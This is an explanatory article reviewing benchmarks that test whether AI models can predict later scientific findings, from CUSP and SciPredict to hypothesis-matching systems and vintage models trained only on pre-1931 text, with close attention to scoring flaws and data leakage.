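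Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26% on Scale AI's *SciPredict*, and human experts scored about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard on the benchmark's page with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and missing all the others would give a score of roughly 10% to 13%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. However, the models did do better on the questions that the experts considered predictable. Some results follow from established principles and others depend on details that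 nobody knows in advance, so an overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

Survey experiments may be more predictable. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 such experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. A later version of the paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's cutoff. However, predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones without being the right size, whereas a numerical answer in SciPredict must fall within the accepted range.

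### CUSP

The broadest test is CUSP, short for Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present it in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asks 17,429 questions about them. They made the questions in four steps:

1. They collected papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, along with prominent AI papers and benchmark records. Because a preprint can appear long before the journal article, they dated each paper by its earliest appearance in several databases.
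2. GPT-4o split each abstract into the problem, the approach and the result, leaving out new names that could identify the paper.
3. GPT-4o wrote questions in four formats. For many advances it also wrote an altered claim that the abstract did not support, with "no" as the correct answer.
4. Another model, Grok-3, removed faulty questions. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 94% of the yes-or-no questions it had kept and 86% of the multiple-choice ones.

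The table gives the results for advances after each model's cutoff.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen by this date? (chance 50%) | 49.1% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| Which of four approaches will work? (chance 25%) | 79.2% | 69.9% | 58.9% | 53.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% |
| Propose a plan (score out of 10) | 5.04 | 4.02 | 4.18 | 3.26 | 3.86 | 3.49 |
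| When will it appear? (median months too late) | 6.5 | 13 | 10 | 26 | 12 | 4 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify a plausible mechanism but can't tell whether an advance will happen. They add that every model scored below the 57% expected from always answering "no", which is the correct answer to 3,656 of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions. This comparison is unfair to the models because their scores average the accuracy on real claims and the accuracy on altered claims. Always answering "no" would score 50% on that measure.

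#### The opioid example

One of the advances concerned the mu opioid receptor, through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. When active, the receptor makes a partner protein release one small molecule, GDP, and bind another, GTP. This exchange can also run in reverse, and in December 2025 researchers reported drugs that promote the release of GTP more than its binding. In mice, small doses of one of these drugs strengthened and prolonged the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

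GPT-5.4 answered five questions about this advance:

- Would a method show this by December 2025? It said no, reasoning that so new and narrow a finding was unlikely to appear by then.
- Would a method show a preference for GTP release without enhancing or prolonging pain relief? It said yes to this altered claim, and CUSP's answer is no.
- Which of four approaches would most likely separate pain relief from side effects? It chose drugs that weaken the signal the receptor passes on. The correct option was drugs that favour GTP release.
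- When would the finding appear? It said November 2029, which was 47 months too late. CUSP's date score is e^(−0.1*d*) for an error of *d* months, so this answer earned about 0.01 out of 1.
- How could a researcher solve the problem? It proposed fitting a statistical model of the receptor and its partner protein to laboratory data, then using that model to design candidate drugs.

#### Whether a score near chance shows poor judgement

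GPT-5.4's first answer was wrong, but its reasoning was sensible. Someone could write thousands of claims as specific as this one, and very few would come true by a given month. If each has a 2% chance, a forecaster who knows this will answer "no" every time, getting all the altered claims right and all the real ones wrong. That forecaster will score 50%, the same as someone flipping a coin. But GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more often than "no" across the test, so it was not following this strategy.

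More seriously, an altered claim can be true. CUSP marks it "no" because the source abstract does not support it, but other research may have demonstrated it. One paper found that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the oxide support in certain catalysts. The altered question added "for particle sizes below 2 nm". The abstract does not mention that size, so the claim may well hold for those particles too.

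Wu and colleagues also let models search the web with no date limit for a sample of 500 advances, so that the models could look up the answers. GPT-5.4's date score rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on the 123 advances after its cutoff, which suggests that it often found the papers. Yet its yes-or-no accuracy rose only from 53% to 55%. Its Brier score was 0.016 on the real claims, which is nearly perfect, and 0.518 on the altered ones, about twice as bad as always saying 0.5. It seems to have found the papers and then accepted the altered claims as well.

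A model that can read the answer doesn't need to predict it, so something other than poor foresight must be keeping the score low. Careless reading is part of the cause. With the same unrestricted search, GPT-4o scored 78% on the yes-or-no questions for the full sample and GPT-5.4 scored 60%, so a model can distinguish many of the altered claims from the real ones.

People also did better than GPT-4o when given the same evidence from before the cutoff. They correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions on 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. This is the best evidence in the study that the models' judgement is at fault. But Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the advances had happened. Participants were told to skip anything they recognised, but their general knowledge of how AI had developed could still have helped them. The comparison also leaves out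 the other sciences and the stronger GPT-5.4.

#### The small difference at the cutoff

Scores differed little between questions about advances made before the training cutoff and questions about advances made after it. On the later advances, GPT-5.4 scored 1.2 points lower on yes-or-no questions and 3.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.1 points higher on yes-or-no questions and 6.3 points lower on multiple-choice questions.

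GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about findings it could have read in training, so its equally low score on later findings is weak evidence that it has particular difficulty predicting them. The similar scores might mean that the models had not memorised the earlier papers. But as with the mathematics questions in *Test of Time*, the rewording by a language model may also have kept the tested models from recognising papers they had seen.

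The multiple-choice result is more convincing. GPT-5.4 kept most of its accuracy on advances it could not have read about, so its score does not depend mainly on recall. Some of that accuracy could still come from clues in the options that GPT-4o wrote. Testing a model on the options without the problem would show how much.

#### Late dates and mismatched plans

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, which Wu and colleagues treat as a bias. Even a perfect forecaster would show some of this pattern because of how the questions were chosen. If an advance is equally likely to appear in any month of the next four years, a reasonable guess is two years from now. But if the test includes only advances from the first seven months, that guess will always look far too late. Llama 3.3 had the best date score despite being the worst model at choosing approaches, which is another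 reason to give the date scores little weight.

Wu and colleagues also wrote some prospective questions, which avoid this problem. For one of them, models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, sooner than any model had predicted.

In the free-text plans, GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for alignment and, judging from its overall average, about 5.7 for feasibility. Wu and colleagues conclude that models produce workable plans that differ from what researchers went on to do. But they describe alignment in one place as a match with the paper's method and in another as whether the plan addresses the stated problem. The grader was also a language model. A low alignment score doesn't show that a plan would fail, since a problem may have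 several solutions.

None of the six models is among the strongest of December 2026. GPT-5.4 scored far higher than GPT-4o at choosing approaches (79.2% against 53.0%), so newer models may well score higher still on that task. Better judgement would help less on the yes-or-no questions, because some of the answers marked correct are doubtful.

### Predicting a paper's impact

A model can also try to predict how other researchers will receive a finished paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. To train models to judge ideas, they built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and was rewarded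 for choosing the paper with more citations.

They then tested the models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. Training raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-30B from 71.7% to 83.1%, and of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 64.7% to 80.9%. Accuracy also improved on papers published after the original models were released, so those models could not have been trained on them. On a separate set of pairs from the training period, the trained Qwen3-30B scored 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

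Some of the larger gains reflect the scoring method. Like Wen and colleagues, Tong and colleagues gave credit only when a model chose the same paper in both orders. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3% on the pairs from the training period, far below guessing, probably because it tended to choose by position. Part of its rise to 61.9% therefore came from learning to ignore the order.

A model might also predict citations by favouring famous authors or popular topics. Tong and colleagues tested for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and with 245 pairs on closely matched topics. On these pairs, training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The trained Qwen3-30B also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, although it had learned only from citations.

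This is good evidence that a model can learn what a research community tends to value and apply this to new papers. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict what research will find, because an abstract usually reports the findings and the model only has to judge how much others will use them. The papers from 2025 had also had little time to collect citations, so the test measures how well the model predicts early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, and a model trained on citation counts may learn to overlook them.

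## Generating ideas and matching them against later papers

Some tests, such as CUSP, have the model choose from a list of approaches. In a harder kind of temporal holdout, the model receives earlier literature, or a problem drawn from it, and proposes its own link, hypothesis or research question. The tester then checks whether papers published after the cutoff contain the same idea. This is closer to what Swanson did with fish oil, but the answers are harder to grade.

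### Predicting links between concepts

Link prediction makes grading easier by keeping the ideas simple. Software turns papers into a graph in which each concept is a node and each reported relationship, such as a drug preventing a disease, is an edge. A discovery is an edge that first appears after the cutoff. The graph in *Hakken* has 254,806 biomedical concepts and 7.1 million edges of 23 types. Given two concepts, the system predicts which types of edge will appear between them. It combines a model of how the graph has grown with a language model that processes sentences about each concept separately.

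The ranking measure is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting edges that come true near the top of its list. Each such edge adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position, and dividing the sum by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If only one edge on a list comes true, the score is 1 if that edge is first and 0.5 if it is third. With a 2020 cutoff, the system scored 0.903 and random predictions scored 0.352, so a score well above zero can be no better than chance.

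The developers tested how predictability decays by setting cutoffs at 1990, 2000 and 2010 and dividing the following ten years into two-year periods. They measured the share of each period's new edges that the system had predicted. That share, averaged over edge types, fell by only 8% over the decade. The decline was nearly identical for all three cutoffs, and the ranking score hardly changed. When the developers replaced the system's scores with random draws from the same edge type, the share was about 0.24 in the early periods, well below the system's own.

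The system's language model, Mistral 7B, came out in May 2024. Its training data probably included many of the links reported in 2000, so the system may not have inferred them from the papers of 1990 alone. *Hakken* calls such leakage very unlikely, which seems too confident for a cutoff more than thirty years before the model's release. More reassuringly, the developers' earlier system, which uses only the graph, had a ranking score of 0.922 on the 2020 test, slightly better than the newer system's. The language model did raise the average share of later edges found from 46% to 61%, but leakage could explain part of that gain.

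As with time slicing, an unconfirmed prediction may simply be untested, so the developers had three tested in a laboratory. Software filtered about 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing, and biologists chose the three from those that remained. The experiments supported two, a link between the genes TP53 and BAMBI and another between RAF1 and TNF, but found no effect for the third. This prospective test is very small, and it measures the biologists' judgement as well as the system's predictions. Testing some pairs that the system had ranked low would show how often such experiments find an effect anyway.

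### Composing a hypothesis from earlier papers

Most hypotheses say more than that two things are related. *MOOSE-Star* treats a hypothesis *h* as a research background *b* combined with a few inspirations, which are earlier papers that each supply a missing idea. If *i*ⱼ is the inspiration added at step *j* and *h*ⱼ is the hypothesis so far, the probability of reaching *h* is roughly

*P*(*h* | *b*) ≈ ∏ⱼ *P*(*i*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁) × *P*(*h*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *i*ⱼ).

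The first factor is the chance of finding the right paper, and the second is the chance of using it well. Choosing papers one at a time makes the search much smaller. There are about 10²¹ ordered combinations of three inspirations from a literature of 10 million papers, but a stepwise search considers only 30 million candidates. When a model wrote whole hypotheses without retrieving any papers, 9.5% passed if the real hypothesis had one inspiration and 0.23% if it had three.

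The test on papers from October 2025 works like this:

1. Language models extract each paper's research question, its background and its hypothesis. They also pick out the cited papers that supplied its main ideas.
2. The system searches a collection of earlier papers for an inspiration. The collection is a tree of clusters with at most 15 branches at each point, so the system can skip most of it.
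3. A model uses the inspiration to write one part of the hypothesis, covering the motivation, the mechanism and the method.
4. If the real hypothesis had more than one inspiration, the system searches again with the new part added to the background.
5. GPT-4o compares each part with the real one and awards up to four points each for motivation, mechanism and method, 12 in all.

In a simpler retrieval test, models had to pick the true inspiration from 15 papers, where guessing gets 6.7%. Training raised a small 7-billion-parameter model from 28% to 54%, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the 14 wrong papers were on related topics. When all 14 were random, the small model got 79%, so the score depends heavily on the alternatives. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) also found that scores depended on the alternatives when models had to retrieve sentences that might inspire a researcher. Scores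 there were substantially higher when the data was split without regard to date, as one would expect if the models had read the test papers in training.

The full search covered 3,035 papers. The true inspiration was among the first 50 results in 28% of 200 test cases, compared with 1.6% by chance. In 16% of all cases, the inspiration was in the first 50 results and GPT-5.4 wrote a hypothesis that scored at least 8 out of 12. For the best small model, the figure was 0.5%.

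The test conditions behind these figures favored the system. The writing model received the true inspiration even if the search had ranked it 50th, whereas a scientist would not know which of the 50 to use. The collection also held only papers that had inspired at least one test paper, which excluded nearly all of the 10 million alternatives. The argument that October 2025 is safely after the training cutoff applies to the small models but not to GPT-5.4, which wrote the best hypotheses.

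An extracted research question can reveal much of the answer, as it did for an October 2025 paper on microglia, the immune cells of the brain and spinal cord, after spinal injury. The first inspiration was a review of how leaking lysosomes (the compartments where cells break down waste) contribute to nerve damage, and the system ranked it 12th. The second was about TFEB, a protein that controls the production of new lysosomes, and the system ranked it first. GPT-5.4's two parts scored 9 and 12. But the research question already mentioned protecting microglia by regulating the integrity of their lysosomes, which is most of the first inspiration.

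The perfect score is also doubtful. In that part, GPT-5.4 suggested that a protein called TREM2 may help microglia withstand injury, while the paper's title says TREM2 impedes recovery. The score measures how much of the real hypothesis the model reproduced, so adding a wrong claim may not lower it.

### Research directions and proposals

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the broader decisions that come before a hypothesis, such as which obstacle in a field to work on. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI research, with most cutoffs at the end of September or December 2025. Models can search only a fixed collection of papers from before the cutoff, and the reference answers come from later papers.

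All the tested models had stated cutoffs before 30 September 2025, but Tian and colleagues also checked 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for later knowledge. They counted a leak only if all five of these conditions held:

1. The answer contains an exact name that a checker can point to.
2. The name identifies one particular paper, method, model, data set or system.
3. A reliable source shows that it first became public after the task's cutoff.
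4. The name does not appear in the question.
5. The name did not come from the earlier papers supplied to the model, which leaves a later document or the model's memory.

A first pass found 117 possible mentions, but none met all five conditions. The models had proposed new work that happened to resemble later work. The check rules out the most obvious leaks, but a model could still pass if it reproduced a later paper's idea from its training data in different words. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not cover shared concepts and that contamination of the training data has not been measured.

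Using agents, which search and revise over several steps, improved persuasiveness more than agreement with later developments. GPT-5.2's persuasiveness score rose from 0.688 by itself to between 0.741 and 0.748 as an agent, while its agreement score rose from 0.619 to between 0.636 and 0.648. One plan from another model scored 0.892 for how well earlier papers supported it but only 0.200 for agreement with what followed. It ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act through a body, such as robots) last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer ranked it first for much the same reason.

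*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) follows an investigation through several rounds. It turns each of 30 neuroscience papers into a tree of subtopics, studies and results. An agent proposes what to study next, and software accepts the proposal if it is close enough in meaning to an item in the tree. All the tested models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. Cui infers that part of their apparent skill comes from memory.

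That is possible, but 30 papers divided into two groups are weak evidence, and Cui had to estimate some of the cutoffs. Performance can also fall after a cutoff even when the model remembers no answers, as Zhang and Stadie found with forecasts. The measure of how much of a tree an agent explores is also flawed, because a hint gives the agent the next step after repeated failures. An agent that never has the right idea could therefore still reach every subtopic. Even with these hints, no model reached more than 36% of the subtopics on average.

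In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes full research proposals. It receives a problem and the challenge that existing solutions fail to meet, both taken from a machine-learning paper published after 1 January 2026. One part looks for a weakness that earlier methods share, another looks for a mechanism that solved a similar problem in a different field, and a third writes the proposal. All three can search only papers from before the cutoff.

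The later papers matter mostly in training, where a third of the main reward came from agreement with the real paper and another third from overlap with its citations. On 277 held-out papers, the headline score averages novelty and quality as judged by a model. The trained system scored 74.6 out of 100, compared with 60.6 for the best rival using the same language model. This score is a poor measure of how often the system anticipated the real paper, because an excellent proposal could share nothing with what the researchers did.

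The trained version does not meet the date condition either. Liu and colleagues split the 2026 papers at random, so the system learned from 14,500 papers published in the same months as the test papers. It could have learned which kinds of methods were popular in early 2026. The untrained version, which avoids this problem, scored almost as well, at 73.5.

### Backtesting research questions

A useful research question may not contain a hypothesis at all. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, proposes to judge questions by what scientists later do with them. The pilot covers the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020:

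1. A system generates questions from 2,512 earlier papers and lists the papers behind each one.
2. The tester freezes the questions before anyone looks at later papers.
3. Software finds the eight papers from 2021 to 2026 whose abstracts are closest in meaning to each question.
4. GPT-4.1 reads them and decides whether they answer the question, address part of it, pose it without making progress, or ignore it. It also decides whether they support or refute the question's premise. In the pilot, a person reviewed these labels.

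Automatic checks keep the earlier and later papers apart, but the protocol cannot ensure that a model was not trained on the later ones, so it only requires each entrant to declare which language models it used. GPT-4.1, which wrote questions for some of the entries, has training data up to June 2024 and had probably been trained on much of the literature it was supposed to anticipate.

Later papers answered two of the ten pilot questions, partly addressed seven, and raised the remaining one without settling it. For example, an influential analysis had found surprisingly little water on the planet HD 209458 b. One pilot question was whether this result was real or came from the analysis's assumptions, with a suggestion to compare independent methods. Three later studies made that comparison and found a normal amount of water.

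The score of ten out of ten was more likely because the later collection included papers found by searching for planets named in the questions. Mao then tested questions from simpler methods against a broader collection of 5,754 later papers to see how well almost any question would score. Each method in the table produced 125 questions.

| How the questions were made | Taken up at all | Answered | Premise refuted |
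|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier papers, fixed wording | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 asked for valuable questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Most-cited papers, fixed wording | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting papers, GPT-4.1's wording | 74% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4.1's own questions were so broad (only 5% named a particular planet or other object) that later papers nearly always touched on them, but papers answered them only about as often as the random questions. The citation-based method had an advantage because its counts included citations from after 2020.

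For the last two rows, a program found pairs of earlier abstracts that disagreed, for example about whether a planet's atmosphere contained a certain chemical. Mao concludes that anticipating research depends mainly on such conflicts and not on the model's memory. A further test with four cutoffs supports only part of this conclusion. The table shows the share of questions answered within about four years, with each figure based on roughly 50 questions.

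| How the questions were made | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, fixed wording | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Conflicting papers, fixed wording | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Conflicting papers, GPT-4.1's wording | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |

Conflicts put into fixed wording beat random papers only at the 2020 cutoff, and did worse than GPT-4.1 alone at the other three. Combining conflicts with GPT-4.1 did best at every cutoff. This includes 2024, where the later papers date from after GPT-4.1's training, so memory of those papers can't explain the result. But the combination beat the fixed wording using the same pairs of papers, so the score depends partly on phrasing, since a sharp either-or question is easier to mark as answered.

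### How reliable a match is

All of these results depend on a judgement that a later paper contains, or answers, the proposed idea. To test that judgement, Mao had two human graders, a non-expert and a professional team, label 90 questions. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

*κ* = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance)).

The agreement score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two human graders scored only 0.17 with each other, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.26 with the professional team. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.60 with each other, so a tester who compared only models would think the labels were much more reliable than they are.

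The choice of judge also changes the scores. GPT-4.1 marked 25 of the 90 questions as answered, while two other OpenAI models marked 2 and 4. Comparisons between methods depended less on the judge. In a separate sample, all three judges marked more of the questions as answered when GPT-4.1 had worded them based on conflicts than when it had written them alone.

#### The wrong-papers control

Giving a judge the wrong papers shows how easily it accepts a match. Mao paired each of the 90 questions with the papers retrieved for a different question. The share that GPT-4.1 marked as taken up fell from 74% to 20%. The judge was therefore responding to the papers' content, but it still accepted one in five pairings that should have failed.

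This gives a rough correction. Suppose the judge accepts every true match and a fraction *f* of the rest. If *m* is the true match rate, the observed rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*f*. With an observed rate of 0.74 and *f* = 0.20, *m* is about 0.68. The true rate may be lower, since the judge is more likely to wrongly accept a non-matching paper on the right topic than a paper retrieved for another question.

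#### Many attempts

Even a strict judge will produce accidental matches if a system makes enough attempts. Suppose a system proposes 100 ideas, and the judge has a 2% chance of calling each one a match when the system has no foresight at all. If the ideas are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

One striking match is therefore no evidence of foresight. The number of matches is more informative. Three or more would happen by accident about 32% of the time, but seven or more only about 0.4%. Comparing the same 100 ideas with the wrong papers would help testers estimate the 2% chance that an idea matches by accident, which they otherwise have to guess. Testers must also count the ideas a developer discarded before publishing the best example.

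Reporting only the matching hypothesis can hide how many attempts the search took. In one *MOOSE-Star* test, the true inspiration came 813th on average among the 3,035 papers. The system writes a hypothesis for each paper it retrieves, so a scientist would have had to sort through hundreds of hypotheses before reaching the one that matched.

Accepting several right answers also raises the chance of an accidental match. Tian and colleagues asked models which research direction would gain momentum, and accepted an average of 4.4 neighbouring directions per task. This gives credit to good answers that differ slightly from the reference, but the score then needs to be compared with that of random choices from the same list.

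The wrong-papers control does not correct for popular topics. If scientists are already working on everything in a small field, later papers will truly address many questions that took no insight to ask. Scoring random questions measures this effect. In the table of five methods, later papers answered 11% of the random questions.

#### Good ideas that nobody tried

Neither control helps with the opposite error. An idea with no match may be wrong, or it may be right but too expensive, unfashionable or early. A backtest that ended a year after Swanson proposed fish oil would have counted the idea as a failure, because the first trial results took two years to appear. One of the ten astronomy questions was about predictions for the James Webb Space Telescope, so nobody could pursue it until the telescope was working, and the first relevant paper appeared in 2024.

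A longer window reduces this error but delays the result. Mao has also frozen 200 new questions, dated 17 August 2026, for scoring against papers from 2027 to 2030. This rules out memorized answers, but a good question that needs an instrument nobody has built by 2030 will still score zero. Tests in which a model carries out the research itself avoid this problem.

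## Language models trained only on old text

An idea can look like a failure because other scientists have had only a few years to test it. This is less of a problem with a vintage model. If its training text ends in 1911, physicists have had more than a century to find out which ideas of that time were right.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper summary of a report in *Nature*.

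The choice of cutoff year affects how much of Einstein's work a model can start from. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, a first calculation of how gravity bends starlight, and the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. He had not yet found the equations that relate the curvature of space and time to matter and energy. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore build on his early steps, but only if its training text included physics papers in German.

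Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, had already proposed a test of this kind for any great scientific breakthrough. By May 2026 the proposal had grown into a protocol:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough. It gathers everything people knew beforehand and removes anything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but gets no other outside knowledge.
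3. The testers set a problem that scientists of the time faced, such as explaining the behaviour of light.
4. The system may ask for experimental results. Experts check whether anyone could have done the experiment in that period. If so, they supply the data. If not, they say so, and the system may design another experiment, which the experts must then arrange.
5. The test ends when the system says that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, its answer must be formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

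A system that passes this retrospective part would move on to a prospective part, in which it would receive all of today's knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. The protocol does not specify how long a system may take or how many discoveries it must reproduce.

The feasibility check in step 4 can allow measurements that nobody had made at the time. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight in 1919, but they had the equipment to try in 1912, so a system could ask for that measurement and get a result that Einstein didn't have in 1915. The testers' choice of clues in step 3 can also give away part of the answer.

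### Why testers train a new model

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why disguising the problem and giving it to a modern model doesn't work for relativity, although it would be easier than training a model from scratch, which is expensive. In the study, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. The pairs came from three historical episodes and two invented ones.

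With the real names, the model got 87% of 60 answers right. With every name replaced, it got 48%, no better than guessing. It still got all 12 answers on the relativity episode right, because it could recognise the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which gives the size of relativistic effects at speed *v*. On the other four disguised episodes, it got 17 of 48 right.

Another shortcut is to train a modern model further on old text. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) compares this with training a small model from scratch, using Earth-centred astronomy. The modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, could write in the style of premodern astronomy before the extra training, so the training did not replace its knowledge with an older worldview.

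The researchers had much more control over the training data of the small model, which had 110 million parameters, but its output was far less stable. Earth-centred statements made up 3.3% of its output before it was trained on the old astronomy and 1.9% afterwards. At that size, even training a model directly on an old theory may fail to teach it the theory.

### Collecting old text

The supply of text largely determines what a vintage model can do. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) set Talkie's cutoff at the end of 1930 because US copyright on works up to that date had expired. They collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, mostly in English because they needed to check the documents themselves.

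*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff close to the one Hassabis proposed. Its developers trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of the tokens, and a collection of Royal Society papers supplied 70 million, or 0.13%. The books include some science, but most of the text comes from the nineteenth century and all of it is in English, so it can include little of the physics that led to general relativity.

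Almost all old text also has to be transcribed by character-recognition software, which makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing, models trained on conventional software's output reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%. The problem is probably worse for pages of equations than for novels, because the software handles only the simplest layouts well.

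Developers then have to remove text that was added to old documents later. Libraries stamp books and insert catalogue numbers, and later editors write introductions and footnotes. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model of London English from 1800 to 1875, sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google". TypewriterLM's developers wrote rules to delete stamps, donor notes, web addresses and similar additions. Levine and colleagues filtered out whole documents using a classifier that looks for short word sequences too modern for the stated date.

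### Teaching a vintage model to converse

After this training, a model only continues text. Developers normally teach it to answer questions by training it on thousands of examples of good answers, written today by people or other models. For a vintage model, those examples would reintroduce knowledge from after the cutoff.

Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on examples from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers to invented requests, and trained Talkie to give the kind of answers Claude preferred. The judge's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on a selection of its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

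The modern judge influenced how Talkie wrote. After this process, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as the judges in future.

TypewriterLM's developers set a stricter rule. If *V*(*p*) is the set of words in an old passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", then an example answer may contain only words from

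*V*(*p*) ∪ *A*.

A program rejected any answer that broke the rule, but allowed small changes such as a different word ending. Claude Opus wrote questions to go with 1,000 of these answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. The developers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions, which gave them 287,860 more question-answer pairs. A modern model still decided which pairs to keep, so it still has some influence, but it is much harder for a fact from after 1913 to enter through an answer.

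The rule reduced quality only slightly. On 376 requests that a person in 1913 could have understood, the version of TypewriterLM with the smaller set of examples won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a vintage model whose developer used unrestricted answers from modern models. The version with the larger set won 42.0% of the time.

### Leaks through wrong dates

Even careful filtering lets some later text through. The 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, which date from 1933 onwards. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

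A few questions are not enough to find such leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports that Talkie called a second world war unlikely and described a present with steamships and penny novels. A tester who saw only those answers would think the model had seen no text from after its cutoff.

TypewriterLM's developers checked more systematically by asking several vintage models about each of 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, all of which a modern model could describe and date. To meet the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and a correct fact that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the fact.

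| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger example set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the models recall few events from any period. By the relaxed standard, TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events it should have known. If it recalls leaked events equally well, a rate of 0.6% means its training text covered about 3% of the later events. The real share could be higher, because a model is less likely to learn an event from one stray document than from hundreds of books. Some of the relaxed passes may also be lucky guesses based on the wording of the question.

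The developers traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a problem with dates in the library catalogue. The main date for a single book is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it may be the year of the first volume. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as text from before 1913 if the series had started by then.

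This leak is especially bad for an Einstein test, because scientists publish in long-running journals. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* began in 1827, and in 1916 it published an account of general relativity in English by the astronomer Willem de Sitter. If a catalogue dated that volume by the start of the series, the filter would let it through. Questions about wars and laws would not reveal the mistake, so a tester would also have to question the model about the later physics. TypewriterLM's developers name the Einstein test as one use that needs a leak-free model.

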